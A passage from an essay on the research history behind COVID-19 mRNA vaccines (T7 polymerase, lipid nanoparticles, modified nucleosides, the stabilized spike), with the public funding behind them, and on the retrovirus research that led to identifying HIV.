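Making the vaccines also required a way to produce RNA in bulk. Manufacturers do this with T7 RNA polymerase, an enzyme first described in 1970 that comes from a virus that infects *E. coli*. William Studier and John Dunn were at Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, studying how the virus attacks bacteria. Studier's laboratory cloned the enzyme and turned it into a system for producing RNA, for which it filed a patent in 1984. The enzyme attaches only to a particular short stretch of DNA and quickly copies what follows, so a manufacturer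 can put that stretch in front of any gene to produce its RNA. Pfizer and Moderna use the system, and Karikó and Weissman used the enzyme for their experiment.

Ramakrishnan's description fits Studier's work much better than Karikó's. Studier's research on how a virus takes over a bacterium was arguably as undirected as Brock's study of hot springs. It was also easier to replace. In 1984 Paul Krieg and Douglas Melton used the polymerase of another bacterial virus, SP6, to make large quantities of mRNA, which frog eggs then translated into protein. If nobody had studied T7, manufacturers could probably have developed SP6 instead. But both enzymes came from the same field of basic research, and that whole field would have been much harder to replace.

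Delivery took longer to solve. Bare RNA breaks down quickly, and the cell membrane repels it because both are negatively charged. In 1965 researchers studying how ions cross membranes found that certain fats assemble into hollow spheres, now called liposomes. By 1978 others had used liposomes to carry mRNA into cells. Philip Felgner, at the drug company Syntex, then made a lipid with a permanent positive charge, which held the RNA much better but caused side effects in animals.

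Pieter Cullis's laboratory at the University of British Columbia found a way around this with lipids whose charge depends on acidity. In an acidic solution they are positive and trap the RNA as the particles form. At the body's normal acidity they become neutral, which makes them less toxic. The lipid nanoparticle combines this ionizable lipid with a helper lipid, cholesterol and a coating of polyethylene glycol. Companies later screened large numbers of ionizable lipids to find more efficient ones. The Canadian government funded much of Cullis's research. The first liposomes came from basic membrane research, but most of the work in the decades that followed was aimed at delivering drugs better.

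### From the laboratory to the pandemic

After 2005, progress depended on companies willing to develop mRNA. Karikó and Weissman tried to commercialize their discovery but could not raise enough money, after which the University of Pennsylvania licensed their patents to Cellscript, a small laboratory supplier, for $300,000. BioNTech, founded in Germany in 2008, planned personalized cancer vaccines. Moderna, founded in Massachusetts in 2010, planned to reprogram cells and deliver therapeutic proteins, and turned to vaccines in 2013. Investors remained doubtful. BioNTech was short of cash in 2019, and its initial public offering that October raised little more than half of what it had originally sought.

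The Institute for Progress argues that mRNA vaccines could have arrived years earlier and that the main obstacle was money. Vaccines earn low margins, DNA vaccines had disappointed, and most experts thought mRNA too fragile. The institute's evidence is that companies quickly solved the remaining problems once governments provided funding in 2020. This probably overstates what money could have done in 2005, because by 2020 developers had better lipids, a stabilized spike protein and several years of human trials with other mRNA vaccines. Still, the 2005 discovery was public for about five years before Moderna existed, and an earlier development effort could have brought the later steps forward.

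BioNTech and Moderna both used modified nucleosides in their COVID-19 vaccines. In final-stage trials, two doses reduced symptomatic cases by 95 percent for the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine and 94 percent for Moderna's. US regulators authorized both in December 2020. Developers had run trial stages in parallel, and manufacturers had begun production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments carried much of the financial risk.

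### What the US government paid

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, tried to trace the public money behind the vaccines. They identified four indispensable inventions: lipid nanoparticles, the synthesis and modification of mRNA, the structure of the spike protein, and the technology for using RNA as a vaccine in people. They listed 205 researchers from 121 patents and published histories, then used the researchers' papers to find 2,676 NIH grants. A grant scored one point if its lead investigator was on the list and another if its title or abstract referred to one of the inventions or to COVID-19. After checking the abstracts of grants with both points, they counted 34 as directly related. They then added contracts from the Department of Defense and from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA),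 which pays for medical defences against pandemics and attacks.

The total from 1985 to 2019 came to 337 million dollars, at 2022 prices.

| Source of money before the pandemic | Millions of dollars | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 148 | Moderna's Zika vaccine, from 2016 |
| Department of Defense | 72 | Vaccine development and trials, at CureVac and Moderna |
| NIH: allergy and infectious diseases | 99 | Laboratory research (71) and clinical trials (27) |
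| NIH: general medical sciences (NIGMS) | 12 | Laboratory research |
| NIH: other institutes | 6 | Laboratory research |

About two thirds of the money came from agencies that wanted usable products against specific threats. Only 12 million dollars, less than 4 percent, came from NIGMS, the NIH institute for general science not tied to a particular disease. On these figures, the premium was small and mostly mission-directed.

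The method makes undirected research hard to find, though. A grant whose abstract named none of the inventions could score only one point, even if it supported the right scientist. Lalani and colleagues classed 603 such grants, worth 5.9 billion dollars, as "indirectly related" and left them out of the total. Many of these surely had nothing to do with vaccines, but undirected work that did contribute would tend to be classed the same way. The study also starts in 1985, a year after Studier's patent filing, and leaves out the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, and the National Science Foundation, whose data were incomplete. It excludes foreign governments, foundations and companies, so Cullis's Canadian funding does not appear. Lalani and colleagues say the total is probably a substantial underestimate, and cite another study that put NIH spending on mRNA vaccines before 2020 at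 943 million dollars. The 12 million dollars from NIGMS is therefore best read as a minimum for undirected research.

To exercise the option, the US government spent 31.6 billion dollars on the mRNA vaccines from January 2020 to March 2022, about 94 times its traced spending over the previous 35 years. Of this, 29.2 billion bought two billion doses and 2.2 billion paid for clinical trials. Lalani and colleagues cite estimates that each dose cost 1 to 3 dollars to make, or at most 6 billion in all. The rest of the purchase price rewarded companies for their own investment and risk. Excluding purchases, the government still spent seven times as much on research and development in those 27 months as in the previous 35 years.

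### A vaccine without modified nucleosides

A third company, CureVac, provides a partial test of how much the 2005 discovery mattered. Founded in Tübingen in 2000, it had long tried to improve mRNA by keeping ordinary uridine and adjusting the sequence so that the RNA encoded the same protein but provoked less of an immune reaction. Its COVID-19 vaccine, CVnCoV, encoded a stabilized spike and used lipid nanoparticles much like Pfizer–BioNTech's.

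In June 2021 CureVac announced that its vaccine was only 47 percent effective in a trial of about 40,000 people, according to Scientific American's *CureVac COVID Vaccine Letdown Spotlights mRNA Design Challenges*. *A third dose of the unmodified COVID-19 mRNA vaccine CVnCoV enhances quality and quantity of immune responses* gives the final figures as 48.2 percent against disease of any severity and 70.7 percent against moderate to severe disease. The vaccine was about half as effective as its rivals, apparently because it lacked modified nucleosides, but the trials also differed in other ways.

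CureVac blamed new variants. Scientists had sequenced the virus from 124 infections in the trial, and only one was the original strain. Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna had tested their vaccines largely against that strain. Variants probably contributed, but they cannot explain the whole gap. In Britain the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine was 92 percent effective against symptomatic disease from the Alpha variant and 83 percent against Delta. In Qatar it was about 75 percent effective against Beta.

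CureVac's dose was also much lower, at 12 micrograms of mRNA per injection, compared with 30 for Pfizer–BioNTech and 100 for Moderna. Peter Kremsner, who led CureVac's clinical studies, thought the low dose was the cause. Recipients of CVnCoV had fewer neutralizing antibodies, which block the virus from entering cells, and protection rises with the level of these antibodies across COVID-19 vaccines.

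However, the dose may have been low because the modification was missing. CureVac tested up to 20 micrograms and found that the higher doses caused too many severe headaches, chills and other side effects. If unmodified uridine caused those reactions, it weakened the vaccine partly by keeping the dose low. This is what one would expect from the 2005 experiment, and the Nobel Assembly concludes that modified bases were critical because they allowed high enough doses. But other factors could have made CureVac's vaccine hard to tolerate, such as the non-coding parts of its RNA, impurities from manufacturing, or fragments that formed because the company stored it at a warmer temperature.

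CureVac's next version weakens the case for modified nucleosides. Gebre, Rauch and colleagues (2021) tested this version, CV2CoV, in *Optimization of non-coding regions for a non-modified mRNA COVID-19 vaccine*. It still used ordinary uridine but had new non-coding regions, the stretches on either side of the protein's instructions that affect how much protein a cell makes. They gave six macaques two 12-microgram doses of CV2CoV and another six the same doses of CVnCoV. Four weeks after the second dose, the median level of neutralizing antibodies was 4,752 with CV2CoV and 196 with CVnCoV. At its peak, the antibody level with CV2CoV was comparable to that of macaques given 30-microgram doses of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine.

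So ordinary uridine does not rule out a strong antibody response. The experiment provides weaker evidence about side effects, which had limited CureVac's dose in people. A day after the first injection, CV2CoV had raised several inflammatory signals more than CVnCoV had. The macaques showed no ill effects, but the study was small and was not designed to test safety. CureVac also helped fund the study, and several CureVac employees were co-authors. Other evidence on the modification is mixed. *mRNA as novel technology for passive immunotherapy*, a review, describes one study in which pseudouridine neither increased protein production nor reduced inflammation when nanoparticles carried the mRNA through the body. Cancer vaccines with unmodified mRNA have also stimulated T cells in patients, for whom some inflammation may be acceptable. The modification has its clearest advantage in vaccines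 for healthy people, who tolerate less inflammation.

Without modified nucleosides, an mRNA vaccine as good as the ones people received would probably have come later, perhaps by a year or more. CureVac published the macaque results eleven months after the first two vaccines reached the US public, and had not yet tested the new version's efficacy in people. But if all mRNA companies had depended on ordinary uridine, they might have found better non-coding regions sooner.

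Somebody else might also have made the discovery before 2020. Immunologists already knew that chemical marks on DNA affect whether the immune system reacts to it, and in 2000 they had identified the receptor involved. The 2005 paper presents its question about RNA as a natural extension of this work. In 2004 another laboratory had independently found that uridine-rich RNA activates TLR7. With other groups so close, a delay of a few years is more plausible than one of fifteen. But the 2005 paper attracted little notice at first, so a later discoverer might have had just as much trouble persuading companies to use the finding, with less time left before the pandemic.

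Without the mRNA vaccines, other kinds of vaccine would have filled part of the gap. Early in the pandemic, many experts expected more from the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike protein, than from mRNA vaccines. Johnson & Johnson used the same approach, and Novavax's protein vaccine was more than 90 percent effective in a large US trial whose results were released in June 2021. These vaccines also drew on some HIV research, since companies had tried both approaches against that virus without success. They would have had to replace many doses, because about 92 percent of fully vaccinated Americans received an mRNA vaccine.

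## The stabilized coronavirus spike

The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines encode a slightly altered version of the virus's spike protein. Their designers replaced two of the 1,273 amino acids in the protein's chain with proline, a stiff amino acid that keeps the spike from changing shape. They took this change from earlier research on other viruses, led by four US scientists. Barney Graham, a virologist, and Kizzmekia Corbett, an immunologist, worked at the NIH's Vaccine Research Center. Jason McLellan, a structural biologist, started in Graham's laboratory and later set up his own at Dartmouth. Andrew Ward ran an electron microscopy laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute in California. Of the usual examples of research that helped in a later emergency, this one is the hardest to call undirected, because the scientists were preparing for dangerous coronaviruses.

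### Why the spike changes shape

Coronaviruses, influenza viruses and HIV all have an outer membrane, which they must merge with a cell's membrane to get their genes inside. They do this with a fusion protein. The coronavirus's fusion protein is its spike, which consists of three identical chains. Each chain has a part called S1, which attaches to the cell, and a part called S2, which fuses the membranes. *Pre-fusion structure of a human coronavirus spike protein* (Kirchdoerfer, Cottrell and colleagues, 2016) describes the process in roughly these steps.

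1. Before fusion, S1 sits on top of S2 and keeps it folded, like a catch on a compressed spring.
2. S1 binds to a receptor on the cell, and the host's enzymes cut the spike. Both events loosen S1, which then comes away.
3. Several short segments of S2 straighten into one long helix, which thrusts a part called the fusion peptide into the cell's membrane.
4. S2 folds back on itself and draws the two membranes together until they merge.

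The spike does not return from its postfusion shape to its prefusion shape, because the prefusion shape is precariously stable and the postfusion shape is very stable. *Tectonic conformational changes of a coronavirus spike glycoprotein promote membrane fusion* (Walls, Tortorici and colleagues, 2017) used electron microscopy to show how extensively the spike rearranges.

An antibody that prevents infection has to attach to the spike before fusion. If the spikes in a vaccine have already changed to their postfusion shape, the immune system learns to recognize a shape that appears only when it is too late. *Chimeric Fusion (F) and Attachment (G) Glycoprotein Antigen Delivery by mRNA* (Loomis, DiPiazza and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the fusion protein of Nipah, a deadly virus carried by bats, gave mice neutralizing antibodies in its prefusion shape but no detectable ones in its postfusion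 shape. Mice given mRNA for the postfusion protein still made many antibodies that bound to it, so a vaccine can provoke a strong antibody response that does little to stop the virus.

### From a failed vaccine to a coronavirus

Graham came to this problem through respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common childhood infection. In 1966 the NIH tested an RSV vaccine made from killed virus. It did not protect the children who received it. Most of them were hospitalized and two died, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Federally funded science laid the groundwork for COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). Vaccination had made later infection worse, an effect researchers now call vaccine-associated enhanced respiratory disease. Graham began studying RSV in the 1980s, and one of his aims was to explain the failed trial.

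Around 2010 he returned to the problem with McLellan, then a postdoctoral researcher. They and Chinese collaborators identified an antibody that attaches to the RSV fusion protein in its prefusion shape, and used it to work out that shape in atomic detail. In 2013 they published the structure in *Science*, and then a redesigned protein that stayed in the prefusion shape. The consortium reports that antibodies against this shape were 16 times as potent as those against the postfusion protein in the 1960s vaccine. The wrong shape helps explain why the old vaccine failed to protect, but only partly explains the harm it caused, which researchers also link to an unbalanced immune response. In 2023 regulators approved the first RSV vaccines, which use the prefusion protein.

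By then the same scientists had moved on to coronaviruses, which had recently caused two deadly outbreaks, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. MERS killed more than a third of known patients. The coronavirus spike was a harder target than the RSV protein because it is unusually large and has a thick coat of sugars. Nobody had seen the whole of it in detail. Kirchdoerfer and colleagues, including the four scientists above, chose the spike of HKU1, a coronavirus that causes mild respiratory illness. They used cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers freeze many copies of a protein, photograph them with electrons and combine the images by computer into a three-dimensional model. Their model had a resolution of 4 ångströms (0.4 billionths of a metre), fine enough to trace most of the protein chain.

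The structure showed how S1 holds S2 in place. It also showed that S2 has to straighten at five points during fusion, which makes it more complex than other proteins of its kind. Kirchdoerfer and colleagues wrote that their findings should allow others to engineer stable spikes for vaccines against "current and emerging betacoronaviruses", the branch of the family that includes HKU1, SARS and MERS.

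### Two prolines

The group did this itself, filing for a patent on a stabilized spike in October 2016, seven months after the HKU1 structure appeared. *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen* (Pallesen, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported the work the following August.

The group had tried changes at several places in the MERS spike. The most successful was placing two adjacent prolines at the bend where one of the folded segments of S2 meets its central helix. Proline's side chain loops back and joins the protein's backbone, so the chain around it cannot bend freely. *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, a 2019 review, explains that the prolines hinder refolding at the bend and so keep the spike from reaching its postfusion shape. The same pair in the corresponding position also stabilized the spikes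 of SARS and HKU1.

*Prefusion coronavirus spike proteins and their use*, a patent by Graham, McLellan and colleagues (2021), describes a test of the design in mice. Groups of five received two 0.1-microgram injections of either the stabilized MERS spike or the ordinary one, three weeks apart. Both injections contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. A control group received salt solution. Two weeks after the second injection, the researchers tested the animals' blood against harmless viruses carrying the spikes of seven MERS strains. The stabilized spike produced neutralizing antibodies that were more potent and worked against more strains than those produced by the ordinary spike.

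In another experiment, the stabilized spike protected mice from a lethal dose of MERS. The experiment compared vaccinated mice with unvaccinated ones, so it does not show that the ordinary spike would have failed.

Graham's group and Moderna then tried the design as an mRNA vaccine for MERS. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, report that mRNA for the stabilized spike provoked a stronger response in mice than mRNA for the ordinary one. Two doses of 1 microgram or 0.1 micrograms fully protected the mice from a lethal infection. At 0.01 micrograms, the mice lost some weight but recovered. There was no sign that a weak dose made the disease worse, which researchers had feared after the RSV trial. *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a 2020 review, used these results to estimate the level of neutralizing antibodies needed for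 protection.

### Research aimed at a family of viruses

Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, highlighted the spike research at a news conference in November 2020 and said people should not underestimate "basic biology research". The research answered basic questions, but the scientists chose those questions because they wanted vaccines. The RSV work was mission-directed, since it aimed at a vaccine against a specific virus. The work on the HKU1 structure was use-inspired, because it explained how a coronavirus enters cells and the researchers wanted to use that explanation against more dangerous coronaviruses.

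The MERS work was close to mission-directed, with an unusually broad mission. Pallesen and colleagues describe their aim as a "generalizable strategy" for keeping coronavirus spikes in the prefusion shape. In the patent, Graham and colleagues cite concern about "the potential for another coronavirus pandemic". The patent's claims cover the spikes of 11 coronaviruses, including some that infect bats, mice or pigs. The NIH gave similar reasons when it advertised the invention to companies. Its notice, *Prefusion Coronavirus Spike Proteins and Their Use*, mentions SARS, MERS and the prospect that other coronaviruses would emerge.

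The funding mostly matches these aims. Fauci's institute paid for Graham's laboratory and helped fund the MERS paper. The HKU1 paper is a partial exception, because Ward and McLellan also used start-up funds from their own institutions. Such funds generally let new laboratory heads choose their subject, so part of the HKU1 work was undirected if judged only by the terms of its funding. The scientists themselves gave the work its practical purpose, and the flexible funding let them pursue it.

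Graham and his colleagues call their method the prototype-pathogen approach. Researchers choose one virus from a family, learn which shape of its proteins provokes the best antibodies, and test a vaccine in animals. If a related virus then causes an outbreak, they adapt that vaccine's design. The group used MERS as the prototype for betacoronaviruses and Nipah for another family, the paramyxoviruses. Corbett and colleagues count 24 virus families besides coronaviruses known to infect people, and argue for sustained research on them.

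The approach addresses a weakness in the case for buying research as an option, which is that any one project is unlikely to be what an emergency requires. By 2017, two recent outbreaks had made another dangerous coronavirus likely enough to plan for, though nobody could have known that one would appear in Wuhan two years later. Research on the family was much more likely to be useful than research on a single strain or a project chosen with no threat in mind. However, a funder who wants to be ready for any virus family must pay for many prototypes, most of which may never be needed. The exact design also may not transfer between families. For Nipah, Graham's laboratory eventually preferred a different design, which joins the stabilized fusion protein to a second protein that the virus uses to attach to cells.

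MERS still has no approved vaccine, although it had caused 2,627 confirmed cases and 947 deaths by 2025, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*. The group's research was used mainly against a virus they had not named, as was the work funded by the NIH's HIV grant to Karikó and Weissman's team, but this group had planned for that possibility.

### Methods developed for other purposes

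Defenders of undirected research can reply that Graham's group relied on knowledge and instruments that nobody had developed for coronaviruses, and the history of the proline method supports them. Biologists determined the structure of influenza's fusion protein in 1981, and in 1993 Chavela Carr and Peter Kim proposed that it worked like a spring. In 1998 Hui Qiao and colleagues put one or two prolines into the spring-loaded region and found that this impaired or abolished fusion. Pallesen and colleagues cite this experiment, as did the US patent examiner. These influenza studies sought a basic understanding of fusion. HIV researchers, who were looking for a vaccine, had also used a proline to stabilize that virus's fusion protein, as Felbinger, Ribeiro-Filho and Pierce (2024) note in *Proscan*.

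The microscopy had even more general origins. To determine the HKU1 structure, Kirchdoerfer and colleagues used a camera that detects electrons directly and software that aligns and sorts images of almost any protein. These tools had only recently become good enough to show proteins in such detail. To hold the spike's three chains together, the researchers attached a piece of a protein from T4, a virus that infects bacteria. The MERS paper also used X-ray crystallography, and its funders included the Department of Energy's Office of Science, whose X-ray facilities serve physicists and chemists as well as biologists.

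This reply is right that the group could hardly have designed a stabilized coronavirus spike by 2016 without better microscopes and earlier studies of influenza. But such methods have enough ordinary uses to justify their funding even without a pandemic, and they led to a coronavirus vaccine design only after somebody applied them to coronaviruses. The case therefore supports spending both on general methods and on applying them to likely threats, and the second kind of research prepared most directly for COVID-19.

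### From genome to first dose

Graham's laboratory had been working with Moderna since 2017 on a way to make vaccines quickly. In early January 2020 they were preparing a trial run with a Nipah vaccine. When Graham's team learned on 7 January that a coronavirus was causing the outbreak in China, they agreed with Moderna to switch the trial run to the new virus. Its genome appeared online on 10 January US time (11 January in China).

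| Date in 2020 | Days after the genome | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 1 | The NIH team adds two prolines to the new spike's sequence |
| 15 January | 5 | Production of vaccine for human trials begins |
| 16 March | 66 | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| 29 May | 140 | The second phase of trials begins |

The researchers added the prolines on a computer, at positions 986 and 987, without first testing whether they would stabilize the new spike. They could take this risk because the design had already worked in related viruses. That February, Graham told the Associated Press that atomic-level detail makes it possible to engineer a stable protein (quoted in Neergaard, 2023, *Years of research laid the groundwork for speedy COVID-19 shots*). Before the first human dose, the team confirmed that cells made the protein correctly and that the vaccine provoked antibodies in mice.

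Beyond vaccines, laboratories used the stabilized spike to develop blood tests for antibodies, and McLellan's group used it to determine the first published structure of the new virus's spike.

But most of the speed came from mRNA. Corbett and colleagues say that preparing cell lines and purified protein for a human trial typically takes more than a year, while manufacturers can make mRNA in weeks. The proline design spared the team a choice between an untested spike and a long search for a better one. The design could not shorten the large trials, which took most of the rest of the year.

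### Vaccines without the stabilized spike

According to Felbinger and colleagues, most approved COVID-19 vaccines contain the two prolines. Several do not, and they offer some evidence of what would have happened without the earlier research.

Developers could start just as quickly without the stabilized spike. CanSino, a Chinese company, began screening volunteers in Wuhan on 16 March, the day of Moderna's first dose, for a vaccine that used an adenovirus to deliver the gene for an unstabilized spike. On 23 April, Oxford began its human trial of a vaccine that also used an adenovirus and an unstabilized spike. Oxford had prepared in a similar way to Graham's group, by testing a MERS vaccine in people before the pandemic.

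Unstabilized spikes could also protect people, as the main efficacy trials found.

| Vaccine | Spike | Delivery | Doses | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford–AstraZeneca (US trial) | Unstabilized | Adenovirus | 2 | 74% |
| Sputnik V | Unstabilized | Two adenoviruses | 2 | 92% |
| CanSino | Unstabilized | Adenovirus | 1 | 58% |
| Johnson & Johnson | Stabilized | Adenovirus | 1 | 66% |
| CureVac | Stabilized | Unmodified mRNA | 2 | 48% |

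The table cannot show how much stabilization helped, because the trials took place in different countries with different variants in circulation. Johnson & Johnson also counted only moderate to severe cases, and outside scientists questioned the data on Sputnik V, Russia's vaccine. The table does show that a vaccine could be useful without a stabilized spike, and that having one did not guarantee a good vaccine. The Oxford vaccine was less effective than the two leading mRNA vaccines, but the difference in delivery may account for much of that gap.

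A fairer test delivers different versions of the spike by the same method, as Johnson & Johnson and its academic partners did in macaques. They chose a spike with two prolines and a disabled cutting site because it protected the animals best. That result supports stabilization, although it does not separate the effect of the prolines from that of the disabled site. The MERS experiments in mice also support stabilization.

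The benefit is probably smaller for vaccines that deliver a gene than for vaccines made of purified protein. After a gene-based vaccine, the recipient's cells hold the spike in their membranes, much as the virus holds it in its own. Electron microscopy of cells exposed to the Oxford vaccine showed many spikes in the prefusion shape, even though that vaccine's spike lacks the stabilizing prolines. A purified spike has to survive manufacture and storage without changing shape, and the prolines also help cells produce more of it. The earlier research may therefore have mattered most to Novavax, whose vaccine consists of stabilized spike protein.

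Pfizer and BioNTech also had an alternative that encoded only the receptor-binding domain, the part of S1 that attaches to the cell. When they tested both vaccines in people in 2020, this one produced similar levels of neutralizing antibodies to the full stabilized spike, and the companies chose the full spike largely because it caused milder side effects. For MERS, *MERS-CoV RBD-mRNA Presents Better Immunogenicity and Protection than the Spike-mRNA* reports that mRNA for this domain worked better than mRNA for the spike. *Evaluation of candidate vaccine approaches for MERS-CoV* reported in 2015 that Graham and others had obtained strong neutralizing antibodies in mice and monkeys with unstabilized MERS spikes, before the proline design.

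Another group might well have found the design before the pandemic. David Veesler's laboratory published the structure of a mouse coronavirus spike in the same issue of *Nature* as the HKU1 structure, and the influenza and HIV studies had already shown that prolines could stabilize similar proteins. Even a two-year delay would have put the discovery in 2019. If nobody had made it by January 2020, researchers could have looked for a way to stabilize the spike during the emergency. Later in 2020, McLellan's laboratory and others found four more prolines that stabilized the new spike further, although they started from a structure that the first two had made possible.

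Without the earlier work, Moderna and Pfizer would probably have started their trials about when they did, but with an unstabilized spike or the receptor-binding domain. Their vaccines would probably still have worked, perhaps with somewhat lower efficacy or more side effects. Even a small loss would have mattered among hundreds of millions of recipients, but much less than having no vaccines from either company.

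## Retrovirus research and AZT before AIDS

Graham's group worked on coronaviruses because it expected another dangerous one, but the scientists whose earlier work helped most against AIDS were trying to understand and treat cancer. When American doctors reported the first AIDS cases in June 1981, nobody knew the cause. Within two years a laboratory had isolated the virus now called HIV, using methods that cancer researchers had developed to look for a virus that might cause leukaemia. AZT, the first drug approved to treat AIDS, dated from 1964 and had failed as a cancer treatment.

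### Copying RNA into DNA

HIV is a retrovirus, a virus that carries its genes as RNA and copies them into DNA after it enters a cell. The enzyme reverse transcriptase does the copying, and *Insights into HIV-1 Reverse Transcriptase (RT) Inhibition and Drug Resistance* describes its three activities. COVID-19 tests also rely on reverse transcriptase.

1. It builds a strand of DNA along the viral RNA.
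2. It breaks down the RNA it has copied.
3. It builds a second strand of DNA along the first.

Another viral enzyme then inserts the finished DNA into the cell's chromosomes. The cell treats this inserted DNA, the provirus, as one of its own genes and makes new viruses from it. The provirus lasts as long as the cell does, which is largely why drugs can control HIV but not cure it.

Howard Temin, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed the provirus, a DNA copy of a virus's RNA genes, ten years before anyone found reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that makes it. John Coffin, then Temin's student, tells the story in *50th anniversary of the discovery of reverse transcriptase* (2021). Temin studied Rous sarcoma virus, which causes tumours in chickens. He noticed that different strains gave infected cells different shapes, which the cells passed on when they divided. The virus's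 genes were RNA, but cells inherit DNA, so Temin suspected that the cells had acquired a DNA copy of the virus. Most biologists believed that genetic information never passed from RNA to DNA, and many ridiculed him. His evidence was also thin. In one experiment the key result was three radioactive counts per minute, over a background of about 1.2.

In 1970 Satoshi Mizutani, working with Temin, broke open virus particles with detergent and added radioactive building blocks of DNA. Radioactive DNA formed, so the particles had to contain an enzyme that made it. David Baltimore at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently did almost the same experiment with a mouse leukaemia virus. Much less DNA formed if he treated the virus beforehand with an enzyme that destroys RNA, which suggested that RNA was the template. *Nature* published the two papers together that June.

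Temin and Baltimore both wanted to know how viruses copy their genes, but much of their funding was for cancer research. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, supported Temin's laboratory through an umbrella grant to his whole department. This let him spend a decade on an idea that his colleagues rejected, which reviewers of separate projects might not have allowed. Baltimore (1970), in *Viral RNA-dependent DNA Polymerase*, acknowledged support from the US Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society. The research was use-inspired under the terms of its funding, but Temin's grant left him about as free as an undirected one would have.

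### The search for a human cancer virus

Baltimore's virus came from a government contractor. By then the NCI was paying for viruses, cells and antibodies on a large scale, because it hoped to find a virus that caused human cancer. In the 1950s biologists had discovered several viruses that cause leukaemia in mice, and in 1958 Congress gave the institute an extra million dollars to pursue the subject, according to Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. From 1964 to 1978 the NCI ran a series of special programmes, eventually called the Virus Cancer Program, to find such a virus and develop a vaccine against it.

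This was mission-directed research on a target that might not exist. The historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that he had looked for a discovery or scientific consensus that justified the programme and could not find one. He likened it to building a rocket for a planet that people could not agree was there. The programme's managers argued that cancer killed too many people for them to wait, so they prepared for vaccine production before they knew whether there was anything to vaccinate against. In the terms of the earlier worked example, they committed to both stages at the start and gave up much of the advantage of an option.

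In fiscal year 1972 the programme spent 42 million dollars through 131 contracts, while the whole NIH spent 120 million on some 2,000 virology grants. *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974), published in the newsletter now called The Cancer Letter, took these figures from a critical review led by the geneticist Norton Zinder. Contractors had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own contracts, and renewal was almost automatic. The programme seemed to Zinder's committee to have become "an end in itself", but the committee did not think the sums too large. It also considered it probable that viruses caused some human cancers, which later work on hepatitis B and papillomaviruses confirmed, but Coffin calls the decade's search for human cancer retroviruses "largely fruitless".

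The search's by-products were more useful. Baker credits the programme with tools and concepts for AIDS research. He had directed the NCI and was defending his own record, but the history of two methods from Robert Gallo's laboratory at the institute supports his claim.

Researchers could look for retroviruses by testing the fluid around cultured cells for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that cells release along with the viruses. But healthy cells contain other enzymes that give similar results. These enzymes and contamination by animal viruses led to so many false discoveries that scientists joked about "human rumor viruses", according to *A historical reflection on the discovery of human retroviruses* (Vahlne, 2009). Gallo's group spent years learning to distinguish the viral enzyme from the cellular ones. *Reflections on Some of the Exceptional Features of HTLV-1 and HTLV-1 Research*,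 which Gallo co-wrote, reports that the resulting test was about 1,000 times more sensitive than electron microscopy.

The other was a way to keep human T cells growing. Gallo (2005) explains in *The discovery of the first human retrovirus* that the group was trying to grow a different type of blood cell, from myeloid leukaemias. It had found a substance that worked but lost the supply when a freezer broke down over a holiday weekend. While the group searched for a replacement, Doris Morgan noticed that fluid from stimulated lymphocytes kept some bone marrow cells, which turned out to be T cells, alive for months. In 1976 the group reported the growth factor responsible, now called interleukin-2.

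In 1979 the group used both methods to detect HTLV-1, the first known human retrovirus, which causes a rare leukaemia of T cells. The *Journal of Virology* rejected the paper reporting the discovery, and another journal published it in December 1980, six months before the first reports of AIDS.

### Identifying HIV

People with AIDS lose the same type of T cell that HTLV-1 infects, so a related virus was a plausible cause. Early in 1983 Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and their colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris took lymph node cells from a patient with swollen glands, a common forerunner of AIDS. They grew the cells with interleukin-2 and tested the fluid for reverse transcriptase by Gallo's protocol, using the magnesium that the HTLV-1 enzyme requires. They found the enzyme on day 15. They then passed the virus to T cells from a healthy donor and from umbilical cords,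 and published their results in May.

This was evidence of a virus, but not yet evidence that it caused AIDS. In May 1984 Gallo's group reported isolating the virus from 48 people, including 18 of 21 with early signs of AIDS and 23 of 64 adults with the full disease. The group found none in 115 healthy heterosexual donors. In a companion paper, 43 of 49 AIDS patients had antibodies to the virus. The group had also found cells that could produce the virus continuously, which made a blood test practical. US regulators licensed a test in March 1985, and blood banks could then use it to avoid infecting patients.

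Vahlne doubts that anyone would have looked for a retrovirus if Gallo had not already found HTLV-1. He was arguing Gallo's case after the Nobel committee honoured only the French scientists in 2008. His claim is probably too strong, because AIDS was spreading through transfusions and clotting products, which pointed to a virus, and veterinary researchers already knew that a cat retrovirus damages the immune system.

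Finding the AIDS virus would have been harder than suspecting that one existed. Without interleukin-2, cultured T cells would have died before they produced much virus, and without the test for reverse transcriptase, the French group would have had little reason to look closely at that culture. The search for hepatitis C suggests how long the delay might have been. By 1975 doctors knew that an unidentified agent was causing hepatitis after transfusions, but nobody could grow it, and scientists identified the virus only in 1989. Even then, they needed reverse transcriptase to copy genetic material from infected blood into DNA. AIDS would have attracted far more effort than hepatitis did, so a delay of several years seems more likely than one of fourteen. During that time there would have been no blood test and no virus to test drugs against.

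The methods were ready only just in time. If doctors had noticed AIDS in 1971, they would have had the newly discovered enzyme but no way to grow the cells.

### A failed cancer drug

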